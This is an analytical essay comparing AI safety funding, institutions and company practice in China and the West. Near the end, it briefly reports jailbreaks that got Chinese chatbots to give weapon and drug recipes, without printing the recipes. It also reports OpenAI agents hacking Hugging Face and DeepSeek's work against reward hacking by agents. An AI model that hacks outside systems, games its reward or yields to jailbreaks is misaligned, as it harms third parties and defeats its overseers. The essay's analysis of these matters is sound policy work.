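Independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, worth $2.2 trillion, and 989 in the United States, worth $8.4 trillion. American billionaires are about four times as rich in total, but American charities received 27 times as much as Chinese ones in 2023. A shortage of rich people therefore does not explain the lack of funding in China.

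| Donors, 2023 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About $16 billion (77%) | About $39 billion (7%) |
| Individuals | About $5 billion (22%) | About $373 billion (67%) |
| Foundations | No separate figure | About $106 billion (19%) |
| All donors | About $21 billion | About $557 billion |

American companies gave only about two and a half times as much as Chinese companies, while American individuals gave about 80 times as much as Chinese individuals. American foundations alone gave five times the Chinese total. Individuals and foundations can fund a strange idea on their own judgement, but company managers usually have to justify a gift to shareholders. Chinese managers also have good reason to choose a cause that officials like.

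The law has a similar effect. Chinese charity expanded quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Corruption scandals followed, and officials worried about grassroots groups. The 2016 Charity Law gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, but it also required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 puts charity work under Communist Party leadership. ChinaTalk interprets the law to mean that the government wanted private money to help deliver public goods it had already approved, but did not want charities to become an independent source of political organisation.

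Chinese law does not forbid donations to AI safety research. Scientific research received about 10% of Chinese donations in 2023, or some $2 billion, and a donor could presumably support a university laboratory in that category. It is much harder to set up a new organisation with its own view of what the country should worry about. Donors also have safer choices, such as health, which received 37% of donations, and education, which received 25%. Of the largest philanthropists, 70% gave to education.

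Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law and 80–90% from domestic sources within a few years of it. ChinaTalk therefore thinks this law may matter more for AI safety than the Charity Law. An American foundation that wanted to give $50 million to a new institute in Beijing would need a partner acceptable to the government, and ChinaTalk doubts that the government would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for the work.

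The small size of Chinese philanthropy would limit funding for safety research even without these obstacles. ChinaTalk's estimate for the West equals 0.04% to 0.11% of American giving in 2023. The same share of Chinese giving would be about $9 million to $23 million a year, enough to fund roughly one or two organisations the size of Apollo Research. That range is too high, because the share was calculated by dividing an estimate for donors throughout the West by American giving alone.

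It is unknown how much Chinese donors give to AI safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that national donation totals do not show how much money reaches independent researchers. ChinaTalk describes most of the few independent organisations as thinly staffed or opaque about their finances, so it would also be hard to calculate a total from their accounts.

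### The British and American institutes

Britain has the larger of the two budgets. DSIT, the government department for science and technology, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million (close to $80 million) a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. The annual budget is a small cut from the £66 million DSIT allocated for 2025/26. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about a sixth less than the 2025/26 budget did.

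Some of the British money goes to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme, led by the institute, with grants of up to £200,000. That is enough for at least 25 projects. A university group could use such a grant to pay a couple of researchers for a year or two without first finding a wealthy donor.

The American institute, CAISI, costs much less. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST for the 2026 financial year, including up to $10 million for CAISI. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House of Representatives urged appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work the following year.

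NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $11 million and requests $28 million for 2027, though Congress decides the final amount. The stated purpose of the increase is to speed up innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and American dominance over foreign competitors. Testing models for dangerous abilities may serve those aims, but it would be wrong to count the whole $28 million as safety funding.

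By ChinaTalk's estimate, Western philanthropic funding is three to seven times the combined budgets of the British and American institutes. The institutes also have non-financial advantages, such as access to classified information and early access to some unreleased models. Their budgets exclude ordinary research grants, which also fund safety work at Western universities.

### Chinese state institutions

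CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, is a network without its own staff. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. At its launch, CnAISDA had an English-only website, a list of ten experts and no named director. ChinaTalk notes that it also began without its own budget.

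In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seem to have competed during 2024 to become the national institute, and organising CnAISDA as a network spared the government from choosing among them. Canada, France and India have also used networks of existing organisations, so the structure alone does not show that China takes AI safety less seriously.

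A comparison of national institutes' budgets would therefore be badly misleading, because it would show no Chinese spending. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI all fund safety tests of models from their own budgets, although Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

Shanghai AI Lab is probably the most important of these institutions for research. If it still accounts for about one in ten Chinese frontier safety papers, it produces five or six a month. It released a safety platform, Shu'an, in 2026. Its spending on safety is unknown, and its total budget would be a poor guide because it also trains its own models.

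BAAI's safety budget is also unknown. ChinaTalk notes that BAAI develops models such as Emu3.5 and that safety has to compete for money with its other work. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, has a narrower purpose. It works much like a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models, but CnAISDA did not list it as a member at the launch. Its budget is unknown as well.

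The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major state funder of basic research, could be one of the largest supporters of university safety work, but how much it gives to AI safety is unclear. Any total would also depend on how safety research is defined, since a project on reliable medical imaging would count only under a broad definition.

National plans give some idea of where state money may go. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in China's plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan calls for managing risks over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. The only dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The plan also encourages exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, a term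 that had not appeared in a major national policy document since 2023.

Concordia AI reports no sum for safety research in the plan, but such plans shape officials' incentives and budgets for years. A university that proposes an early-warning system for failures of AI agents can now cite a national priority. The plan's wording applies less directly to research on whether a future model might secretly resist retraining. More money for AI safety in general could therefore leave some alignment problems as poorly funded as before.

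### Universities

Chinese safety research happens mainly at universities because the alternatives are limited. Chinese nonprofits need more official approval than American ones and mostly provide conventional social services, according to Cognitive Revolution. A professor who becomes interested in AI risk already has a salary, students and an institution that can legally receive grants. Labenz thinks Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American universities did, though more slowly than American nonprofits.

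This makes the field hard to enter for anyone who does not want to become an academic. While living in Beijing, ChinaTalk's writer met many talented people who would gladly have worked on AI safety full time, but they had no clear path apart from an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of other positions. Graduates who cared about AI risk eventually had to find a "real" job. A young American in the same position can apply to a training programme such as MATS and then join a small nonprofit, without a doctorate and often for good pay.

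Academic careers also affect which ideas people pursue. Doctoral students need publications within a few years, so a new robustness benchmark is a much safer choice than a theory of how superhuman systems might deceive their supervisors. Labenz found Chinese safety work less speculative than American work and more concerned with reliability and the protection of minors. He asked a professor who had written many safety papers whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, as people in San Francisco do. The professor said no and seemed surprised that anyone did. He said they also did not read *AI 2027*, an American scenario of rapid AI progress, which he called too political.

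Chinese academics, especially eminent ones, can still say alarming things about AI in public. Andrew Yao, who leads Tsinghua's College of AI, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing about AI. Yao has won a Turing Award and received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. A student with neither might be less willing to build a career on the same claim. The restriction on unpopular ideas is therefore probably weaker for eminent academics than for new researchers, who are the most likely to bring new ideas.

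Labenz acknowledges that American universities have cautious careerists too. The difference is that an American researcher who cannot interest a university may still find a donor.

Tsinghua's AI safety hub, which opened at the College of AI in July 2026, could widen the choice in China. It is modelled on Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers from different organisations share space and ideas. The hub plans to host visiting researchers from abroad and to pay for its students to visit similar centres. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

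The hub's most unusual feature is its funding. Speakers at the launch said the money came from neither the government nor the university, and Labenz supposed it was philanthropic. The amount is unknown. If he is right, private money can reach AI safety in China through a respected university, which would fit the donors' habit of giving to education. The hub would still operate within Tsinghua's rules, so private donors would have a narrower opening than an independent nonprofit sector would give them.

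### Company grants to outside researchers

AI companies sometimes pay outsiders to do safety research. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund for independent alignment research led by the British AI Security Institute. That is only a few per cent of what OpenAI's 200 or so full-time safety staff probably cost in a year, but it could pay for nearly 30 university grants of the largest size offered by the institute's Challenge Fund.

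A shared fund protects researchers better than a contract with the company would. A professor who depends on OpenAI for next year's grant may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about its models. That pressure is weaker when a public institute leads the grant selection, although the fund's managers still have a reason to keep donors happy.

It is unclear whether any Chinese developer makes comparable grants. Companies supply most charitable giving in China, about $16 billion in 2023, so a general lack of corporate giving doesn't explain why no equivalent is visible. Chinese companies do support outside work through joint projects, such as the security framework for agents that Ant Group wrote with Tsinghua. These projects give academics access to real products and engineers, but the company also has a say in the research question, so they are less suitable for research that might conclude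 a product should not be on the market.

### Safety testing as a business

Commercial services are the part of China's system that depends least on grants and gifts. Companies must file public chatbots with the internet regulator, which gives them an immediate reason to buy help. One vendor that ChinaTalk contacted offered to write the filing documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the regulator rejected them, but the customer would have to improve the model.

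More established firms also sell technical work. RealAI offers simulated attacks, robustness tests, content filters and monitoring after release. Its services also cover interpretability and scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It publishes research and has an agreement with the AI company SenseTime. BotSmart combines filing help with tests of "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to evaluate the output of customers' models. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell similar services, often as extensions of their cybersecurity products.

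The size of this market is very uncertain. BotSmart's sales literature puts China's AI safety market at more than 89 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2024 and 242 billion yuan by 2028, with yearly growth of 22.3%. These figures are inconsistent, because growth at that rate would bring the market to only about 199 billion yuan by 2028. The 2024 figure is also hard to believe as a measure of AI safety. Even if each of 6,000 filings had cost 80,000 yuan, the highest price ChinaTalk heard, the total over several years would be 480 million yuan, or about half of one per cent of the supposed market for 2024 alone. If the 89 billion yuan figure is meaningful at all, most of it must be for something else, perhaps ordinary cybersecurity.

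The West also has commercial safety firms, but less of their business comes from legal requirements. Holistic AI and Credo AI help companies document risks and prepare for rules such as the EU's AI Act, while Haize Labs and Patronus AI test models for weaknesses. Many of their customers worry about lawsuits or their reputation, or want a safer product. Donors pay for much of the deeper research, so it does not have to make a profit.

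A testing firm has a conflict of interest when the company it tests pays its fees. In China the customer usually wants to pass a particular examination, and a refund for failure gives the vendor a strong incentive to learn what the examiners look for. This can make products safer in the ways the regulator cares about, but no one is paid to find a new danger that would delay the launch. Western testers face a similar problem when developers choose and pay them.

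The Chinese market for safety testing could expand quickly. If regulators began to require tests of whether chatbots help users make biological weapons, every company with a public chatbot would need them, and firms such as RealAI already employ people who could run them. ChinaTalk expects AI agents to create some of the demand for testing. A fixed bank of questions cannot cover everything an agent might do with a payment system, so companies that face penalties for an agent's actions would need testers who actively look for failures. Without new requirements, the market for deeper testing may stay small.

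### Independence, continuity and access to the state

The strongest argument for Western philanthropy is that it funded AI safety before officials took the subject seriously. ChinaTalk's writer recalls that in 2019, ideas that are now fairly mainstream still sounded like science fiction. Philanthropic funding let researchers pursue them without having to convince a ministry or a frontier company that they mattered. A state system can expand a field once leaders accept it, but it is less likely to fund one they consider absurd.

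Private funding does not guarantee variety, however. If a few large donors share the same theory of AI risk, researchers with a different theory may find no one willing to fund them, much as they would with a single state funder. A nonprofit can also lose most of its budget when one donor changes priorities or a company's share price falls.

American government support has been unsteady too. In ChinaTalk's discussion, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz recalled that senior figures in the Trump administration had openly mocked AI safety. They began to take it more seriously in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic briefed them on what its Mythos model could do. The proposal to more than double CAISI's budget is consistent with this change in attitude, and another change could reverse it. Britain has published its allocations to 2029/30, which makes planning easier, though they decline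 in real terms.

In China, Tsinghua, CAICT and the Academy of Sciences will almost certainly exist in ten years, and the Five-Year Plan gives them reasons to keep working on AI risks until at least 2030. But an institution can survive and still cut its safety budget. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, could move researchers from safety to model development without closing anything or announcing a cut. Its safety spending is unknown, so outsiders might not notice for a year or more.

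China's greatest advantage is its safety researchers' access to the people who make the rules. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security-testing centre, according to AI Safety in China. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. A researcher at his lab who finds a new danger can easily reach the officials who could turn a test for it into a national standard, while METR or Apollo would have to persuade companies and legislators one at a time.

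CnAISDA gives some of the same experts another platform. It hosted the plenary session on AI safety at the 2025 World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Singer and colleagues note that Chinese academics often advise senior leaders, and that university presidents are generally party officials, who keep research in line with national objectives. The ties that let professors warn the government about AI therefore also make it risky for them to criticise the government's own AI plans.

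More money would probably relieve different shortages in China and the West. ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle in China is material rather than ideological. If so, even $10 million a year for fellowships could make a large difference, because it would give graduates who already care about AI risk a way to work on it. The same sum would add at most 4% to Western philanthropic funding for safety research, and a new Western nonprofit would still have to compete with AI companies for staff. The Tsinghua hub may be the first good test of ChinaTalk's argument, if it can pay young researchers for several years to work on questions that no ministry has asked them to study.

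## Explanations for the difference between Chinese and American companies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more research on severe risks than any Chinese company, and their models are harder to jailbreak. Observers offer five explanations. People in China may worry less about such risks. Chinese companies, being behind the frontier, may wait for the leading companies to encounter each danger first. They may lack the chips and money for safety research. They may expect the state to set safety standards. They may also do more safety work than outsiders can see.

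Some Western companies do about as little safety work as the Chinese ones, which complicates all five explanations. A cause that exists only in China cannot explain why xAI has hardly any safety staff, or why Mistral has published neither a safety framework nor a paper on extreme risks.

### Less concern about severe risks

One explanation is that Chinese leaders and developers think an AI catastrophe is unlikely or distant, so they spend little on preventing one. This view is common in American politics. According to Cognitive Revolution, about half of American arguments over AI policy end with the claim that China does not care about AI safety. If this explanation were correct, Chinese leaders would rarely mention severe risks, and developers would skip even inexpensive precautions.

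Xi Jinping now often mentions the risks of AI. In a speech to scientists on 8 July 2026 he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. In that speech, reproduced in full in Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He ended by saying that the faster AI develops, the more promptly China must improve its measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

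It is less clear what Xi meant. Sheehan explains that "controllable" AI in Chinese policy has at various times meant AI under state control, AI under human control, and industrial systems that do not malfunction. The phrase about human control dates from 2021 and is the standard wording for the second meaning, but "loss of control" could refer to any of the three. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. Even so, officials and professors seeking money for alignment research can now quote Xi in their applications. The speech is therefore better evidence about future funding than about companies' past spending.

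Official experts have been less concerned. In a report summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

People who think China is unconcerned also point to its reaction to an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in September 2026. The essay urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The state-owned China Daily called the campaign "self-serving", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

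This is weak evidence, because the essay also asked Washington to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. Beijing would have rejected these measures however much it feared AI. State media also attacked Amodei's opponents. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who saw both American positions, slowing AI development and refusing to slow it, as ways of containing China.

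The Global Times editorial itself warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. On the day China Daily published its attack, a Chinese standards committee released a new safety framework that warned of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps making itself more capable, a danger Amodei had also cited. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. President Trump also dismissed the slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", so China's refusal alone does not show that it cares less about AI risk than the American government does.

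The evidence about developers is more mixed. Senior leaders of one large Chinese technology company insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, whereas Graylin and colleagues found that developers had little concern about loss of control. Both accounts may be right, since a company can worry about terrorists using its model without worrying about losing control of it.

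A leader's stated worries do not reliably predict a company's spending on safety. Musk endorsed the slowdown, yet his company xAI employs almost no one to work on safety. Lower concern may well explain why Chinese developers do little research on loss of control, but it explains much less about the rest of the gap. It also does not describe China's top leaders in 2026 well.

### Following behind the frontier

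One explanation is that a company trailing the leaders can safely test less. It releases abilities that the public has already had for months, and on this view any disaster those abilities were going to cause would probably have happened by now. If this is right, Western followers will resemble Chinese ones, and any company will take more care as it catches up.

Labenz attributes this reasoning to Meta when it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, about a year behind the frontier. Meta had a safety policy and tested its models, so it was using the argument to justify open release, not to skip testing. He thinks some Chinese start-ups now reason similarly. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reports hearing a version of the argument from several Chinese experts, who expect the Americans to meet any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time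 to block a risky release.

Mistral fits the prediction well. It trails the leaders, releases open weights and publishes almost nothing on extreme risks, although it may have other reasons for publishing so little. By contrast, Meta has started publishing a safety framework and some research on extreme risks since Llama 3, though far less than the leaders.

The reasoning has a weakness that grows as the gap narrows. Suppose that some ability is dangerous enough to cause one serious incident a year on average, at a steady rate. The probability of at least one incident within *t* years is

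1 − *e*^(−*t*).

A company a year behind would have a 63% chance of seeing an incident before its own release. With a lag of six months, which Webster gives as the usual estimate for China, the chance falls to 39%, so the follower would probably see no incident and release a dangerous model.

The leading companies' safety record may also be misleading, because their models usually run behind filters and monitoring. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted. Even if nothing terrible happens under those conditions, the same ability could be dangerous in an open-weight model that anyone can alter.

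Followers also need to be able to reverse a mistake. Chinese officials seem to believe they could do this by ordering cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model and removing it from the Chinese internet. Labenz finds this plausible inside China. But no other government has that much control, so copies abroad would remain in use.

Z.ai provides the best evidence for this explanation. It released GLM-5.3 in stages and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The model was close to American models at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so the company had become more careful in the area where it had nearly caught up. Z.ai also admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, and it promoted the release as a gift to defenders, so publicity may have been part of the motive.

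Chinese policy has followed a similar path, according to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group. She writes in DigiChina's forum that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and began to say more about it as the models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether they will act on it.

### Scarce chips and money

Several people at the 2026 World AI Conference told Graylin that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because companies short of computing power have less to spare for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let China have more chips. They assume that testing needs a lot of computing power and that companies cut it first. If they are right, companies with plenty of chips should do more safety work.

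Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the best international ones, and that adapting models to the Huawei chips takes up engineers' time. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Chinese companies are also short of money, since text chatbots earn little inside China.

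Basic safety tests are cheap. Suppose a company tests its model with 20,000 harmful questions, each in 30 versions that use different jailbreaks, and each answer runs to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At an assumed $2 per million tokens, the resulting 600 million tokens would cost $1,200, or perhaps twice that if another model graded the answers. Any company that can train a leading model can afford this. Writing a safety framework takes almost no computing power. A shortage of computing power is a better explanation for a lack of expensive work, such as interpretability research on very large models or long tests of agents.

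American companies with ample computing power do not reliably perform better on safety. Meta and xAI have plenty of chips but weak safety records. Within China, Alibaba runs a huge cloud business and Z.ai is a small developer, yet their scores in the Future of Life Institute's index are almost identical. Labenz nevertheless had the impression that China's large technology companies take safety more seriously than its start-ups, though he could not tell whether this was because they had more money, more mature habits or more to lose.

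A Chinese company with more chips might still use few of them for safety. If it divided its chips as Anthropic did in its sample week, about six of every hundred new research chips would go to safety, and a company trying to catch up might well assign fewer. The people who made the argument to Graylin also had an interest in it, since they wanted Washington to relax its restrictions.

Chip restrictions may affect safety more by encouraging Chinese companies to release model weights than through their effect on testing. Moonshot could not serve all its customers, but releasing Kimi K3's weights could let other companies run the model for them. Webster also says Chinese start-ups release weights partly because they have difficulty serving users while training new models. When other companies run a model, it lacks the developer's own filters. But the restrictions probably also delay when Chinese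 models become dangerous, which their supporters consider the whole purpose. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### The state sets the standards

Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies have not published safety frameworks because they see setting standards as the government's job. A company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. If this is right, Chinese companies would do well where a rule exists, do little where none does, and change quickly when the rules change.

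The Chinese state gives AI companies orders. The internet regulator is in contact with them weekly and sometimes daily, and it held back their chatbots for about six months in 2023 while it wrote standards. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

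Chinese companies do not just wait for instructions, however, and evidently feel free to argue about standards when a rule would cost them money. The regulator's first draft of its rules on generative AI, in April 2023, required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars objected in public while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version was much less strict.

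Publishing a framework for managing frontier AI risks is not taboo in China. According to AI Frontiers, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published one in July 2025. The lab is state-backed and may have more freedom to do this than a company has. But Z.ai, which is a company, promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, so it cannot have thought doing so was improper at the time.

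Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called relying entirely on government guidance for highly advanced AI "complete passivity". The Chinese government has given detailed guidance on what chatbots may say, but FLI found no binding national rules on the most extreme risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the regulator has been in no hurry to write new rules. The regulator prefers to exert influence through a framework that the standards committee TC260 updates every year. A company that leaves catastrophic risks to the state is therefore relying, for now, on voluntary guidance. The reviewers' criticism of that strategy is sound, but it is too harsh for Z.ai, which reports an internal control plan and an emergency drill.

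China's government may also find it hard to set good standards for the most advanced models. Graylin's co-author Paul Triolo considers Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of such models, but he sees little public evidence that the lab can legally demand access to a company's model before release. The American government is not much better organised. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

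American companies have more freedom than Chinese companies to set their own rules. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" pledge that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which leaves audits to the companies' own boards. But American companies have also updated their frameworks ahead of legal deadlines, which suggests that they respond to law as well. Part of the difference in published frameworks may therefore come from what Chinese and American laws require, rather than from how seriously companies take the risks.

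*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that the Chinese government already has the means to make companies adopt safety policies. If it used them and companies produced serious policies within months, that would be strong evidence that they had not done so earlier because they were waiting for government instructions.

### Safety as political control

Some critics think Chinese companies follow the state's priorities faithfully, and that those priorities have little to do with safety in the Western sense. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter from the China Media Project, argues that Beijing treats AI governance mainly as a way to raise China's standing and advance the Communist Party's political goals.

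Several sources indicate that Chinese regulators' approach to AI safety prioritizes content control. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* notes that the internet regulator sits directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, and that Party definitions of "safety" make up a substantial part of its tests for AI models. Singer and Sheehan trace the priority on content control to the rules of 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the official standard for responding to AI emergencies puts content security first and does not explicitly address frontier risks. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators also said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

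Labenz replies that this account is incomplete rather than wrong. The companies he met thought they had largely solved the problem of forbidden content, and people everywhere were discussing whether they could keep AI agents under control. Official documents now cover a wider range of risks too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the 2025 version of TC260's framework warned that open models would help criminals train malicious ones, but offered little remedy. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

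The two concerns can also support each other, since a party that wants to control everything has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control. Webster remarks that Xi would surely like to avoid the disasters that worry AI safety researchers, whatever else he means by control.

The critics are right about most of what Chinese companies have had to pay for so far, such as keyword lists and banks of test questions. Labenz's reply is more convincing about where policy is heading. Companies are likely to spend according to what regulators enforce, which for now is mostly content rules.

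### Disclosure and measurement

The last explanation is that Chinese companies do a good deal of safety work that nobody counts. They publish less of it, and outsiders often compare their models without filters to American services with filters. Hardly anyone defends the strongest form of this explanation, that there is no real difference in investment, but SemiAnalysis and Labenz argue for more modest versions. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink when a measure does not depend on publication and when testers use the service a company offers.

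The first prediction is partly right, as the narrower gap in FLI's grades for current harms suggests.

The second explanation fits the evidence less well. The China Media Project tried to jailbreak DeepSeek on the company's own website, where its "risk control system" was presumably running. Its testers easily obtained accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and napalm, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max chatbot also gave them detailed recipes. People had used the same simple trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. These tests are from 2025, but FAR.AI's attacks on a newer DeepSeek model in 2026 also succeeded through the company's official API. Neither unpublished safety work nor testing without the company's filters can explain these results.

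More disclosure would not always make Chinese companies look better. When Z.ai disclosed its safety staff to FLI, for instance, it reported only a small product-safety team. The gap in research and testing is real, though poor disclosure probably exaggerates it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the existing evidence fits several explanations. A company may have published no safety framework because it is indifferent to safety, because it is used to leaving standards to the state, or because it keeps its safety work secret. The observations below would better distinguish between these explanations.

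| Observation | Would support | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company reaches the frontier and adds costly safeguards before any rule requires them | Following behind the frontier | Less concern; waiting for the state |
| Chips become plentiful, but safety's share of computing power does not rise | Less concern | Scarcity |
| Beijing requires tests for dangerous capabilities, and companies produce good ones within months | The state sets the standards | Scarcity |
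| A confidential audit finds large safety teams that have never published | Disclosure and measurement | Less concern; scarcity |
| Companies go on skipping cheap tests after a serious accident at a rival | Less concern | Following behind the frontier |

Evidence on whether chip supply explains the difference may come soon. Huawei has scheduled the full version of its new 8,192-chip system for the last quarter of 2026, and Triolo expects Chinese developers to gain more access to Nvidia hardware abroad. But outsiders will learn little from this unless at least one Chinese company publishes the share of its computing power that it uses for safety, as Anthropic has done.

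Most of these explanations are compatible, and some reinforce each other. A shortage of chips helps keep Chinese companies behind the frontier, and trying to catch up uses staff and computing power that could have gone to safety. Developers who expect American companies to encounter each danger first have less reason to worry about it themselves, and even less reason to act early if they also expect the state to tell them when it has become serious. Only the strong claim that Chinese companies secretly invest as much in safety as the leading American companies conflicts with the rest, because if it were true, there would be no difference for the other four to explain.

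The idea that Chinese companies rely on the leading companies to discover dangers is now getting a first natural test. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a serious and public loss of control at a leading American company. If the idea is right, Chinese companies should now be spending more on containing their own agents. By October Concordia AI was reporting on DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. But DeepSeek's work could also be a response to agents attacking its own systems, or to Chinese regulators, who had begun to warn about loss of control. Companies such as Mistral, which no Chinese regulator supervises, would make a useful comparison. If they also tighten their controls on agents over the next year, the leaders' example probably matters more than orders from the Chinese government.
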